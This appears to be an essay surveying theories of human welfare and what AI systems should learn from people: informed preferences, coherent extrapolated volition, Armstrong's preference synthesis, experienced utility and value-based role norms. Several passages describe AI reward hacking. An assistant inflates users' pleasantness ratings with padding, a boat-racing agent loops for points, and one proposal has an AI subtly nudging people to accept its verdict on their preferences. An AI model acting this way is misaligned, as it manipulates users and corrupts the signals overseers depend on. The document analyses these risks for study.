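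The view can explain how people misjudge their own good without relying on a list of things that are good for everyone. If an assistant warns the man with the harsh email that his sister will stop speaking to him, it corrects his prediction without questioning his values. The view is therefore less paternalistic than it may sound, because the standard for correcting him comes from his own aims. It also suits an assistant that has more information than its users about medicines, contracts and timetables. If a user asks for the cheapest flight, and the assistant has information that she will miss the connection, few people would want it to book the flight without comment.

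The man's case is harder than the woman's, however. He may have known how his sister would react and sent the email anyway because he was angry. Correcting for anger, unlike correcting for ignorance, changes the man himself and not just what he knows. Philosophers who hold the view have disagreed about how many such changes to allow.

### From Mill's judges to Railton's adviser

Mill required only that his judges had experienced both of the pleasures they compared. In his view, the better pleasure is the one that all or almost all of them decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling of moral duty. If these competent judges disagree, the majority decides. They are real people, so one could ask them. Mill expected them to rank the pleasures of thought above those of the body, but he knew that some people who have enjoyed both settle for bodily pleasures. He replied that these people had lost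 their capacity for the pleasures of thought. That may be true of some of them, but the reply also lets Mill disqualify any judge who disagrees with him.

Henry Sidgwick replaced the panel of judges with an improved version of the person herself. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he considered the idea that a person's good is what she would now desire if she accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, the consequences of everything she could do. The economist John Harsanyi later distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind most helpful to rational choice. The requirement about state of mind lets him set aside the man's anger. Harsanyi also excluded hostile preferences such as sadism and envy.

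Richard Brandt thought that knowing the facts was not enough to make a desire rational, since a smoker can recite the statistics on lung cancer and still want a cigarette. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he defined a person's rational desires as those that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. Allan Gibbard objected that vividness can also distort desires. A diner who pictured his companions' insides vividly enough might never want to eat in company again, but that would hardly show that dinner with friends is bad for him.

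In a 1986 paper, Peter Railton changed the question from what a person's fully informed self would want for itself to what it would want for the ordinary self. He imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton makes the change because what the informed self wants for itself can be a poor guide to what is good for the ordinary self. For example, a woman visiting Lisbon for the first time may need a guidebook, even though she would have no use for one if she knew everything about the city. David Sobel, one of the main critics of such theories, accepts that this change avoids confusing the interests of the two selves.

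### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) adapted the idea to a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. In harder cases, the AI would find Fred's volition by modeling his mind and working out how his wishes would develop.

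The result becomes less certain the further the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky describes the uncertainty with three measures. "Distance" is how difficult it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now, "spread" is how unpredictable his wishes become, and "muddle" is how far they contradict one another. Fred's wishes would be muddled if he would refuse a banana when offered one but complain if he did not get one.

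For humanity as a whole, the AI would look for what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." and had grown up farther together. Knowing more deals with the diamond example, and thinking faster deals with cases where a person would find a better plan after another week of thought. Being more the people we wished we were deals with wishes that people reject in themselves. If Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Growing up farther together allows for the fact that people form their values by living and arguing with others, so the AI should not model each person alone.

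People's extrapolated wishes may still diverge. In a remark quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky says that the AI should act only on the parts that cohere. Where a person's or a society's values could develop in several ways, it should keep the options open and let them decide. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, says that if nearly everyone would want to survive but people would still differ about pizza toppings, the AI should protect their lives and not interfere with their pizzas.

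Yudkowsky suggests that coherence should differ from a majority vote, so that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to require one. For example, if there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying all of it. In the same essay, he gave these rules about influence less importance because he had come to see them as guesses about what would make a pleasant future. He also feared that building in compromise from the start would make it too hard to adopt better rules later.

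Nobody knows how to carry out such an extrapolation, and Arbital describes it as a poor goal for the first very advanced AI. Developers would also find it hard to tell a bad definition of extrapolation from a real lack of agreement. According to Arbital, if an AI found no agreement even about survival, its developers should suspect that they had defined extrapolation badly. But Arbital also warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally seemed to work would probably still have flaws that the developers couldn't see.

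Yudkowsky set a much stricter limit for people who help each other. He argued that a friend should not extrapolate your wishes past the point where you would readily agree, because human guesses are unreliable and humans are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. Present-day assistants also have to guess at their users' minds from limited evidence, so the same limit seems right for them.

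### Armstrong's synthesis of preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors, proposed a more piecemeal method. *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast about his research agenda, presents the method as a way for the AI to do most of the work of inferring preferences while people supply the right assumptions.

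The method starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences. Each compares situations that differ in one respect, as when someone thinks she would rather be rich than poor. Armstrong looks for these comparisons in a person's mental picture of the world, not in her behaviour, and he calls this choice a normative assumption. An AI could elicit or predict more of them with hypothetical questions, which have to be short because a long conversation may create a preference the person did not have before.

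Some preferences are about other preferences, such as a wish to be less envious. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the next step as sorting partial preferences by level and combining them from the top down. Higher-level preferences change the weights of those below. The result is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history of the world.

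For example, suppose that the man with the email has a wish to hurt his sister that night with a weight of 3, and a wish to stay on good terms with her with a weight of 2. He has also told the assistant that he does not want to act on his anger. If this higher preference halves the weight of the first wish, the wish to stay on good terms is stronger, by 2 to 1.5. If it removes only a quarter, the wish to hurt her is still stronger, by 2.25 to 2. His instruction shows which way to adjust the weights, but someone still has to decide by how much. Armstrong does not let higher preferences override others automatically. In his view, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not override a strong love for a particular person.

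The method corrects factual mistakes but leaves a person's moral character largely unchanged. If someone wants to date a particular woman only because he wrongly expects this to make him happy and respected, the AI should keep his wish for happiness and respect but steer him away from her. If he is bigoted and doesn't want to change, the utility function will include his bigoted preferences.

Much of this cannot yet be done. An AI would need to know what people's thoughts refer to and how strongly they hold each preference, and there are many reasonable ways to set the weights. Armstrong hopes that all of them would avoid disaster. He also expects people to object when a machine tells them what they really prefer, and has suggested that it might be acceptable for a safe AI to nudge them subtly towards accepting the result. That would give up one of the view's main attractions, that people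 use their own judgment to correct their preferences.

### Why correct preferences at all

David Enoch raised a problem for anyone who thinks that preferences make things good. We check a watch's batteries because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, and a weak battery may make it show the wrong time. If the watch determined the time, its reading would be right whatever the state of its batteries. Similarly, if a person's preferences determine what is good for her, it is hard to see why we should improve her information before consulting them.

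One answer is that the woman with the glass preferred the drink she imagined, not the poison. If she were informed, her preference would be about the drink actually in the glass. This answer works well for mistakes about facts, but it does less to explain why the man's preferences should count only when he is calm, since he may have understood exactly what he was sending.

The evidential view avoids this difficulty. If preferences are evidence of a good that does not depend on them, a person's being calm and well informed matters because it makes that evidence more reliable, just as good batteries make a watch more reliable. An AI developer can therefore accept much of the case for informed preferences without accepting that welfare consists in satisfying them. The drawback, which Sarch and Hersch identified, is that judging when the evidence is good requires some prior idea of welfare.

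### Whether one adviser can know every life

Full information about a life seems to include what it is like to live it. Sobel (1994) asks how one adviser could know this about every life a person might lead. He gives the example of an Amish person who does not know what the rest of society offers. This ignorance is part of what that life is like, so an adviser who has already lived as a city lawyer can't experience it properly. The adviser could live each life with no memory of the others and get all the memories back at the end, but there is no reason to expect sound judgment from someone who has just recovered from repeated amnesia and remembers hundreds of conflicting lives.

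Connie Rosati, writing a year later, doubts that the adviser's verdict would have authority even if such an adviser could exist. Taking in all that information might change the adviser's character so much that the actual person would not recognise her judgment as one to follow. Sobel similarly worries that an adviser used to vast knowledge might see an ordinary human life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and might even want it to end.

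These objections apply much more strongly to ideal preferences than to modest corrections. The woman needs only one fact about the glass, and she would accept the judgment of a version of herself who knew it. Fumagalli accepts this distinction and calls the ideal version extreme and untenable. He defends only informed preferences, and says that how much information a person needs may vary with who she is and what she is choosing. That seems sensible, but someone then has to decide which facts are enough. A developer who tells users a drug's survival rates but not its side effects has already influenced their informed preferences.

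### Whether a consistent preference lies beneath the errors

Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit, whichever is at eye level. Many behavioural economists would try to find out what he would choose if he made no errors, an approach called preference purification. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no general reason to think that such inner agents exist.

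They object that the man may not have made any error. He knows what cake and fruit are, and neither choice depends on a false belief or faulty reasoning. Even perfect reasoning would not settle how much he should want cake. Correcting for errors could therefore leave him with two preferences, one for each arrangement of the counter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values.

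Fumagalli replies that informed preferences need not already exist in the mind. We can check whether a preference meets the conditions on information and consistency without a theory of how the person formed it. Economists can also use evidence other than choices, such as eye-tracking to show whether a shopper noticed an option and factual questions to show whether she understood it. Where her choices still vary with the setting, he would settle for a range of values. If a woman will pay up to €5 for a box of fruit in one display and up to €8 in another, an AI assistant can conclude that she would gain from buying it at €4 and lose from buying it at €9, but it can't tell whether she should buy it at €6.

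This answers the claim that the view needs an inner rational agent, but it leaves open the possibility that informed preferences don't settle many choices. How many depends partly on how people respond when they see their own inconsistencies, which experimenters have studied directly. In a 2022 study, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck paid participants to say which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries and could revise any choices that broke the rules they had picked. Many did so, and Fumagalli cites the result as evidence that people see some of their inconsistencies as mistakes. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball used a similar design with Cornell students and hypothetical retirement investments. When the students reconsidered conflicting answers, their new answers were on the whole more consistent.

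By contrast, many participants in a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky continued to violate a principle of rational choice after reading arguments for and against it. Under this principle, a choice between two gambles should not depend on an outcome they share. Reflection seems to remove some inconsistencies but not others. None of the three experiments tested whether people's revised choices were better for them, and people may revise a choice simply to look sensible after someone points out a contradiction.

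### Too many ideal selves

Even if reflection always produced a consistent preference, different kinds of reflection might produce different preferences. Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that idealising a person generates too many ideal selves to settle what she should do. One version of her might have spent ten years reading philosophy and another ten years travelling. Full information about heroin includes knowing exactly how it feels, and a third version who knew this might want nothing else. All three know more than she does, but they may give her different advice.

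It is hard to choose between ways of idealizing a person's preferences without assuming the answer. The facts do not settle the choice, because the question is which facts should be allowed to change her, and how. Her present wishes might settle it, but they can conflict, and she may be wrong about which kinds of reflection to trust. Asking her ideal self to choose is circular, because the process being judged would have shaped that self's judgment, much as a cult's training would probably lead someone to approve of the training.

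The problem is harmless when every reasonable version agrees, as they all would about the glass of poison, but it becomes serious even in ordinary decisions. Imagine a 60-year-old nurse who is deciding whether to retire now or at 65. She has overlooked two facts: most of her friends are colleagues she sees only at work, and her knees are getting worse, so the long walks she has planned for years may be impossible by 65.

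If an assistant mentions her friends first, she imagines empty weeks. When it then brings up her knees, she pictures herself walking alone, and she decides to keep working. If it mentions her knees first, she starts planning routes. When it then brings up her friends, she thinks about which of them to invite, and she decides to retire. Either way she ends up with the same information, makes no obvious mistake and is content with her decision.

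An assistant that saw only one of these conversations would record a firm, informed preference. It could discover the effect of the order by comparing many people. Suppose it talks to 200 nurses in the same position and picks the order for each at random:

| Order | Retire now | Keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Friends first, then knees | 30 | 70 |
| Knees first, then friends | 70 | 30 |

If we ignore chance differences between the two groups, at most 30% of the nurses would retire whichever order they heard, since otherwise more than 30 in the first group would have retired. By the same reasoning, at most 30% would keep working whichever order they heard. The order therefore decides the choice for at least 40%. It could decide it for everyone, if 70% act on the consideration they hear first and 30% on the one they hear last. Even if equal numbers had retired in the two groups, the order could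 still have mattered, because opposite effects can cancel out.

If a nurse's decision depends on the order in which she hears the facts, the assistant should not infer that she prefers either retirement or work. Both conversations gave her the same facts, so more information of that kind cannot settle which she prefers. The assistant can still infer that she wants to keep her friends and to go on long walks while she can, because those wishes were the same in both conversations. They count in favour of part-time work or a few months of unpaid leave. Either option would also leave her free to change her mind, much as Yudkowsky recommends where extrapolated wishes diverge.

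The assistant could also tell her about the effect and ask again. Arbital suggests something similar for a person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions on a pizza. The AI could work out what she would ask for if she understood that her preferences were circular. If the answer depended on how the AI explained this, the AI could give her whatever she would pick with all three in front of her, give her the one she would enjoy most, or make sure that the pizza was safe and let her choose. It would then be relying on her actual choice or her enjoyment, because she would have no single informed preference.

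## The view that felt experience and aversions count

A woman with a migraine is badly off while it lasts, whatever she chose beforehand or would choose on reflection. Hedonists build their theory of welfare on facts like this, and most philosophers who reject hedonism still accept that pain is bad for whoever feels it. On this view, an AI should learn what is good for people mainly from how things feel to them. This helps when someone has no settled preference, informed or otherwise. A baby cannot rank her options or rate an assistant's advice, but a nurse can usually tell when the baby is in pain.

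The other main argument is that people often choose by predicting or remembering how things feel, and they do both badly. In 1998 the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman asked students in California and the American Midwest how satisfied they were with their lives, and how satisfied they thought a similar student in the other region would be. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but both expected the Californians to be more satisfied. In *Objective Happiness*, Kahneman (1999) calls this kind of mistake a focusing illusion. People who imagine moving to California give the weather far more weight than it has in daily life.

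### Experienced, remembered and decision utility

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used the word "utility" for a thing's tendency to produce pleasure or prevent pain. Economists later used it for a number inferred from choices. In 1997 Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin proposed reviving Bentham's meaning and giving the different meanings separate names. Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and remembered utility is how good or bad she later judges the experience to have been. When the man in the example sent the harsh email to his sister, his choice revealed decision utility. His relief that night and his misery over the following month were experienced utility.

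To value a whole episode, Kahneman would add up its moments:

total experienced utility = sum of (feeling at each moment × how long the moment lasts)

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) illustrate the sum with a course of painful daily injections. If every injection hurts equally, the total pain is proportional to the number of injections. Adding moments of misery therefore makes an experience worse, a rule they regard as close to a law of logic. Calculating the sum requires a scale with a true zero between pleasant and unpleasant, on which a given number always stands for the same intensity. Researchers collect the ratings by contacting people at random times of day or asking them to go through the previous day episode by episode.

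### The cold-water experiment

People's memories do not follow this rule. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), by Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and two colleagues, reports an experiment in which 32 male students each went through two painful trials. In the short one, a student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long one, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15 °C. This was still painful, but distinctly less so for most students. The experimenters then let each student choose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

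People's memories of an experience seem to depend mostly on its worst and last moments, and very little on how long it lasted. Suppose a student's discomfort is 8 out of 10 for the first 60 seconds of both trials, then falls steadily from 8 to 5 over the extra 30 seconds of the longer one.

| Measure | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total discomfort (rating × seconds) | 480 | 675 |
| Average of the worst and last moments | 8 | 6.5 |

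The long trial is about 40% worse by the first measure and about 19% better by the second. Each student had been through both trials and so met Mill's requirement for a competent judge, and most of them chose the trial with more pain.

An AI trying to spare such a student pain should go by his moment-by-moment discomfort and recommend the short trial. It could also tell him that the long trial is the short one plus 30 more seconds of pain, which would probably change his mind.

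Remembered utility matters more when a memory affects what people do next. In 2003 Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman reported a randomised trial with 682 patients having a colonoscopy, a bowel examination that was often painful. For half of them, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were somewhat more likely to return for another. An AI that counted only the pain in the clinic would advise against the extra minutes. If it also counted the suffering from cancers that go undetected when patients don't return, it might recommend the extra minutes.

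### Aversions as evidence

Choices and comparative ratings rank options without showing whether any of them is good. When a woman cries out and pulls her hand from scalding water, her reaction shows that the water is bad for her, without comparing it to anything else. But her aversion is much weaker evidence of what to do instead, since she might like a warm bath, a cold bath or no bath.

Eagerness is also a poor guide to enjoyment. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues studied mice with unusually high levels of dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in motivation. The mice ran faster towards a sweet reward than ordinary mice did but showed no more signs of liking it. People with addictions often describe a similar gap between wanting and liking. Pain can also occur without aversion, since patients given morphine sometimes report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers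 them. In such cases, the aversion seems to be better evidence than the sensation of how badly off the patient is.

All this concerns aversions to what a person is feeling now. A fear of something in the future is a forecast, and it can be wrong. Many people without a disability fear acquiring one, for example, and their forecast may be wrong. Suppose a woman who dreads the dentist expects two hours of fear at 6 out of 10 and half an hour of drilling at 5. Multiplying intensity by hours gives a total of 14.5. If she stays at home, her tooth will ache at 3 out of 10 for two hours a day, which comes to 180 over a month. Her fear is unpleasant and belongs in the sum, but it is a bad reason to cancel the appointment. Similarly, a person's phobia of dogs is evidence that meeting a dog would be unpleasant for her, but not that the dog is dangerous. An assistant that always steered her away from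 dogs would spare her the fear each day but help to maintain the phobia.

Sometimes a person correctly predicts pain and accepts it. A runner whose legs hurt near the end of a marathon would be annoyed if her AI assistant ordered a taxi. Her aversion is still evidence that the last few miles feel bad, and it becomes misleading only if the assistant treats it as her judgment of the whole race.

### Whether people choose what they expect to make them happier

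If people always chose what they thought would make them happiest, their choices and feelings would conflict only when they predicted wrongly. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people do choose this way. The study had 2,699 participants: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. It described pairs of options and asked participants which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. One pair was a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed only 6.

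The two answers matched 83% of the time on average. The mismatches mostly ran in one direction:

| Options | Group | Answers matched | Most common mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income | National sample | 92% | Happier with sleep, would choose income (7%) |
| Sleep or income | Denver patients | 87% | Happier with sleep, would choose income (12%) |
| Sleep or income | Students | 75% | Happier with sleep, would choose income (23%) |
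| Selective or more sociable college | Students | 75% | Happier at the sociable one, would choose the selective one (22%) |
| Passion or practical career | Students | 62% | Happier following a passion, would choose the practical career (35%) |
| Apple or orange | Students | 95% | No clear direction |

The students' percentages exclude answers that an option would make no difference to their happiness. The researchers included the fruit scenario as a check because they expected only happiness to matter in it. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. The students' choices and predictions matched least often in the scenarios modelled on decisions they considered important.

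Benjamin and colleagues also asked students how each option would affect other parts of their lives. A sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status helped explain what they would choose, after allowing for their own happiness. Happiness was still by far the best single predictor.

The choices were hypothetical, and some people may have matched their two answers to seem consistent. The results also can't show how happy anyone would have been. But misprediction can't explain every conflict between choice and feeling, because more than a third of the students said they would choose the career they expected to enjoy less. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* asks whether such choices are mistakes or whether scientists have misunderstood what people want. A student may take the practical job to support her parents or because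 she overrates money, and an assistant would have to ask her which it was.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) compared a choice involving real money with later reports of well-being. In 2018 they recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before that year's midterm elections. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. From the roughly 1,660 people who asked for less than $102, they randomly chose some to receive $102 for staying off Facebook.

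Leaving gave people about an extra hour a day, some of which they spent watching television alone or seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. They scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than the control group on an index of happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 54th. The closest measure of experienced utility came from text messages asking people how they felt during the day. Their answers also suggested an improvement, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

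*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* reports a larger follow-up before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations. Northeastern University's *Taking a Break From Facebook and Instagram Can Boost Emotional Well-Being* says the study had over 35,000 participants and the benefits were roughly 15% to 22% of those from an average psychological treatment.

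People demanded about $100 to give up Facebook, even though using it left them feeling slightly worse on average. Those who left put a lower value on it afterwards and used it less, so some of them had probably mispredicted the effect. They may also have asked for more than they expected to lose, since people tend to ask more for giving a thing up than they would pay to get it, and Kahneman suspected that losses weigh more heavily in decisions than in experience. But Facebook also gave them news and contact with other people, which they may have wanted even if using it made them feel worse.

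The evidence here for favoring people's feelings over their choices is weaker than it looks. Everyone in the experiment knew whether they had left Facebook, and some may have reported feeling better because they thought they should. The first study also left out the people who valued Facebook most. An assistant could reasonably suggest a trial month to a user considering leaving, but the average effect is too small to justify overruling a user who wants to stay.

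### Aligning AI with the brain's reward signals

An AI might look for people's good in something more basic than their choices or reports. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin starts from Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people value. He points out that people can value things by choosing them, desiring them, judging them good or taking pleasure in them. Their brains may also contain a reward function, a rule that assigns values to what happens to them and through which they learn to value other things. Butlin asks whether this reward function would be a good target for AI.

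The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. One simple version has this rule:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose a child who has never eaten ice cream gives it a value of 0, the sugar and fat produce a reward of 10, and her learning rate is 0.2. After one taste she values ice cream at 2, after two at 3.6, and after five at about 6.7. A child with the same reward function who never tasted ice cream would never learn to value it. Butlin regards the reward function as a person's most fundamental values because her other values depend on it and on her circumstances. He suggests that food, sex and some social contact are probably innate rewards and that injury and illness are probably innate punishments, while people have to learn to value books, sports and particular friends.

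He proposes testing any such target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. He judges this using a list of goods that philosophers have defended, including pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. A life high in reward would contain plenty of food and little physical suffering. If the brain's social rewards require real relationships, it would contain those too. Knowledge and achievement look more likely to be missing, but some researchers think that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, the life would include at least some of these goods as well.

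Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. In the standard theory, a reward is a signal that reaches the learner from outside, but an animal's brain has to produce the signal itself. If the learner is only the part of the brain that receives the signal, a wire that stimulated that part could provide a very rewarding life. It is also unclear how reward relates to pleasure. If they are the same, a pleasant simulation would score as highly as a real life. Finally, people may have several learning systems with different reward functions, or none that fits the theory.

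The last problem seems the hardest for a developer. If two systems in the same brain reward different things, brain data alone cannot show which one represents the person's preferences, for much the same reason that behaviour alone cannot separate her wants from her errors. Butlin also tests reward against a list of goods, which supports using reward signals as evidence of welfare more than it supports maximising them.

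### What feeling leaves out

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most readers would not plug in for life, apparently because they want to do things and have real friends, not just feel that they do. Sigmund Freud, dying of cancer, is said to have refused strong painkillers because he preferred to stay in pain and think clearly.

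In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2010) thinks objections like these count against economists who want policy to aim at making people happy. He adds that "happiness" is too ambiguous to serve as that aim. He thinks information about happiness may sometimes be useful, but that economists do better to keep measuring welfare by preference satisfaction. He also criticises Kahneman's idea of "objective happiness", which treats welfare as the sum of momentary pleasures. Alexandrova (2005) points out that such a sum misses relevant information that a person learns only in retrospect. For example, a woman might enjoy a year of a colleague's friendship and then discover that he was using her to get a promotion. She rated her pleasure accurately at the time, but she would no longer call it a good year.

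The new hedonists have replies to these objections. *Welfare as Happiness* (Buccafusco, Bronsteen and Masur, 2010) defends the view that welfare is how people feel from moment to moment over their lives. On this view, the colleague's betrayal harms the woman through the misery she feels once she finds out. A rating of how someone feels right now is also less ambiguous than the word "happiness", and "preference" has several meanings too. People may refuse Nozick's machine partly because they dislike giving up the life they have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, close to half wanted to stay. This weakens Nozick's objection but doesn't remove it, because the others would have given up the only life they knew for a real one.

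Kahneman himself eventually gave up on happiness as a goal, according to UCLA Anderson Review. In *Utility and Happiness*, Kimball and Willis (2023) call the relation between felt happiness and utility an unresolved question and suggest a middle position. They divide happiness into a lasting mood (one good among others, like health) and a brief elation or disappointment that follows news about how one's life will go. If they are right, a woman whose delight at a new job fades within weeks may still be much better off with the job. Her delight was evidence that the job was better than she had expected, and an AI should not take its fading as evidence that the job is no longer good for her.

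### How people use the scales

Reports of feeling also depend on how people use words and numbers. One American survey asks whether people are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Suppose half the people in one town answer "very happy" and half "not too happy", while everyone in a second town answers "pretty happy". If the answers are scored 3, 2 and 1, both towns average 2. If "very happy" is scored 4 instead of 3, the first town averages 2.5 and appears happier. If instead only the score for "not too happy" changes, from 1 to 0, the first town averages 1.5 and the second appears happier. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that many published comparisons of happiness depend on assumptions of this kind.

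Comparing randomly assigned groups, as Allcott and colleagues did, reduces the problem because both groups should use the scale in the same way at the start. But it doesn't help if the treatment changes how people use the scale. Someone who spends a month away from photographs of her friends' holidays may judge the same life by a lower standard and rate it 7 instead of 6. People used to hardship may also rate their own lives highly even when their lives are going badly.

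In 2006 Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger proposed a measure that avoids part of this difficulty. It is the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is negative. If someone rates all her feelings two points too high, their order stays the same, so her share does not change. But the measure counts an hour of mild boredom the same as an hour of agony if each is the strongest feeling at the time.

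### When a system can change the reports

David Silver and Richard Sutton suggested in 2025 that AI systems could learn from signals in the world, such as a user's heart rate or hours of sleep, and rely less on human judgments of their answers. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes objects that their plan does not solve the problem of controlling what such a system would end up trying to do. A system rewarded for a signal has a reason to change it by any means it can find.

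The cold-water experiment suggests how this could happen with reports of feeling. If an assistant is scored on how pleasant users later say a conversation was, it could spend an hour failing to fix a woman's tax return and then add ten minutes of friendly chat. Her rating would go up, although she had lost more of her evening. Scoring the assistant on her mood from moment to moment would prevent this, but it would also reward the assistant for steering her away from a sad novel or a visit to her dying father.

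Developers can make it harder for an assistant to influence what users report by asking users how they feel at times the assistant cannot predict, through someone other than the assistant, and by keeping the answers out of its training. The last precaution is easy to undo by accident. If a company tests ten versions of an assistant and releases the one whose users report feeling best, it has selected for high reports even though it trained none of the versions on them, and the released version may be the one best at influencing what users say.

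## The view that values and role norms should guide the AI instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, and that the people these systems affect should be able to agree to those standards. Preferences would still be useful as information about what people value, but satisfying them would no longer be the aim. Doctors, for example, follow standards for when to do what a patient prefers and when to refuse. If a patient with a cold asks for antibiotics, which do not work against viruses, a good doctor explains this and does not prescribe them, even if the patient would leave happier with a prescription. If the same patient turns down an operation that the doctor recommends, a good doctor accepts her decision.

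### How values produce preferences

While economists usually take preferences as given, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people work out their preferences from their values and reasons. In their account, a person judges her options by several values, such as honesty and kindness, weighs these judgments against one another if she can, and then acts on the result.

Suppose the man with the email scores each draft out of 10 for honesty and for kindness:

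| Draft | Honesty | Kindness | Total with equal weights | Total if honesty counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Conciliatory | 5 | 7 | 12 | 17 |

A man who values both honesty and kindness is choosing between a conciliatory and a harsh draft of an email. When he is calm, he weighs the two values equally and prefers the conciliatory draft. If anger makes him give honesty twice the weight, he prefers the harsh one, although his view of how honest and kind each draft is hasn't changed. An AI that recorded only the choice he made when angry would learn that he prefers harsh emails. An AI that had learned his two values could also help him plan a phone call that was both honest and kind.

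Sometimes people cannot weigh their values against one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If she thought them equally good, an extra euro a month in either country would make her prefer that country, and it obviously would not. A utility function cannot represent her position because it gives each option one number, so it must either rank one option higher or rate them equal.

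An AI could use ranges instead of single scores. If staying is worth between 3 and 8 to someone and moving is worth between 4 and 7, an assistant has no grounds for recommending either. This is a good argument against single scores but a weaker one for learning values, because people can be as unsure of their values as of their preferences.

### What a rating measures

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that ratings mostly record how good a response is of its kind, not how good it is for the user. The people who rated responses for InstructGPT, for example, judged how well each one followed the instructions. A rater can tell which of two resignation letters is clearer and more polite without knowing whether the writer should resign, so an excellent letter can still be a disaster for the person who sends it.

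This may explain why the man gave a thumbs-up to the conciliatory draft but sent the other. He could have been rating the quality of its writing. It also means that developers who say they align AI with people's preferences are often using ratings to teach it standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A reward model that has learned those standards has not learned what would be good for a user over the next year.

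The argument applies best to paid raters who follow written guidelines. A user's thumbs-up on advice about her divorce doesn't show whether she found the advice well written, comforting or helpful.

### Gabriel's six targets

Before developers can decide what to learn from people, they need to know what they want the AI to do. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six possible targets:

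| Target | What the AI does | A main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user literally says | The user may get what she asked for and not what she wanted |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | She may be misinformed or intend harm |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | People choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | She could still want to harm herself or others |
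| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Stealing may be in her interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | Someone has to choose the values |

Following instructions literally can defeat their purpose, as King Midas found when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Similarly, an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Revealed preferences have a further weakness, because people's behaviour provides little evidence of what they would prefer in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies.

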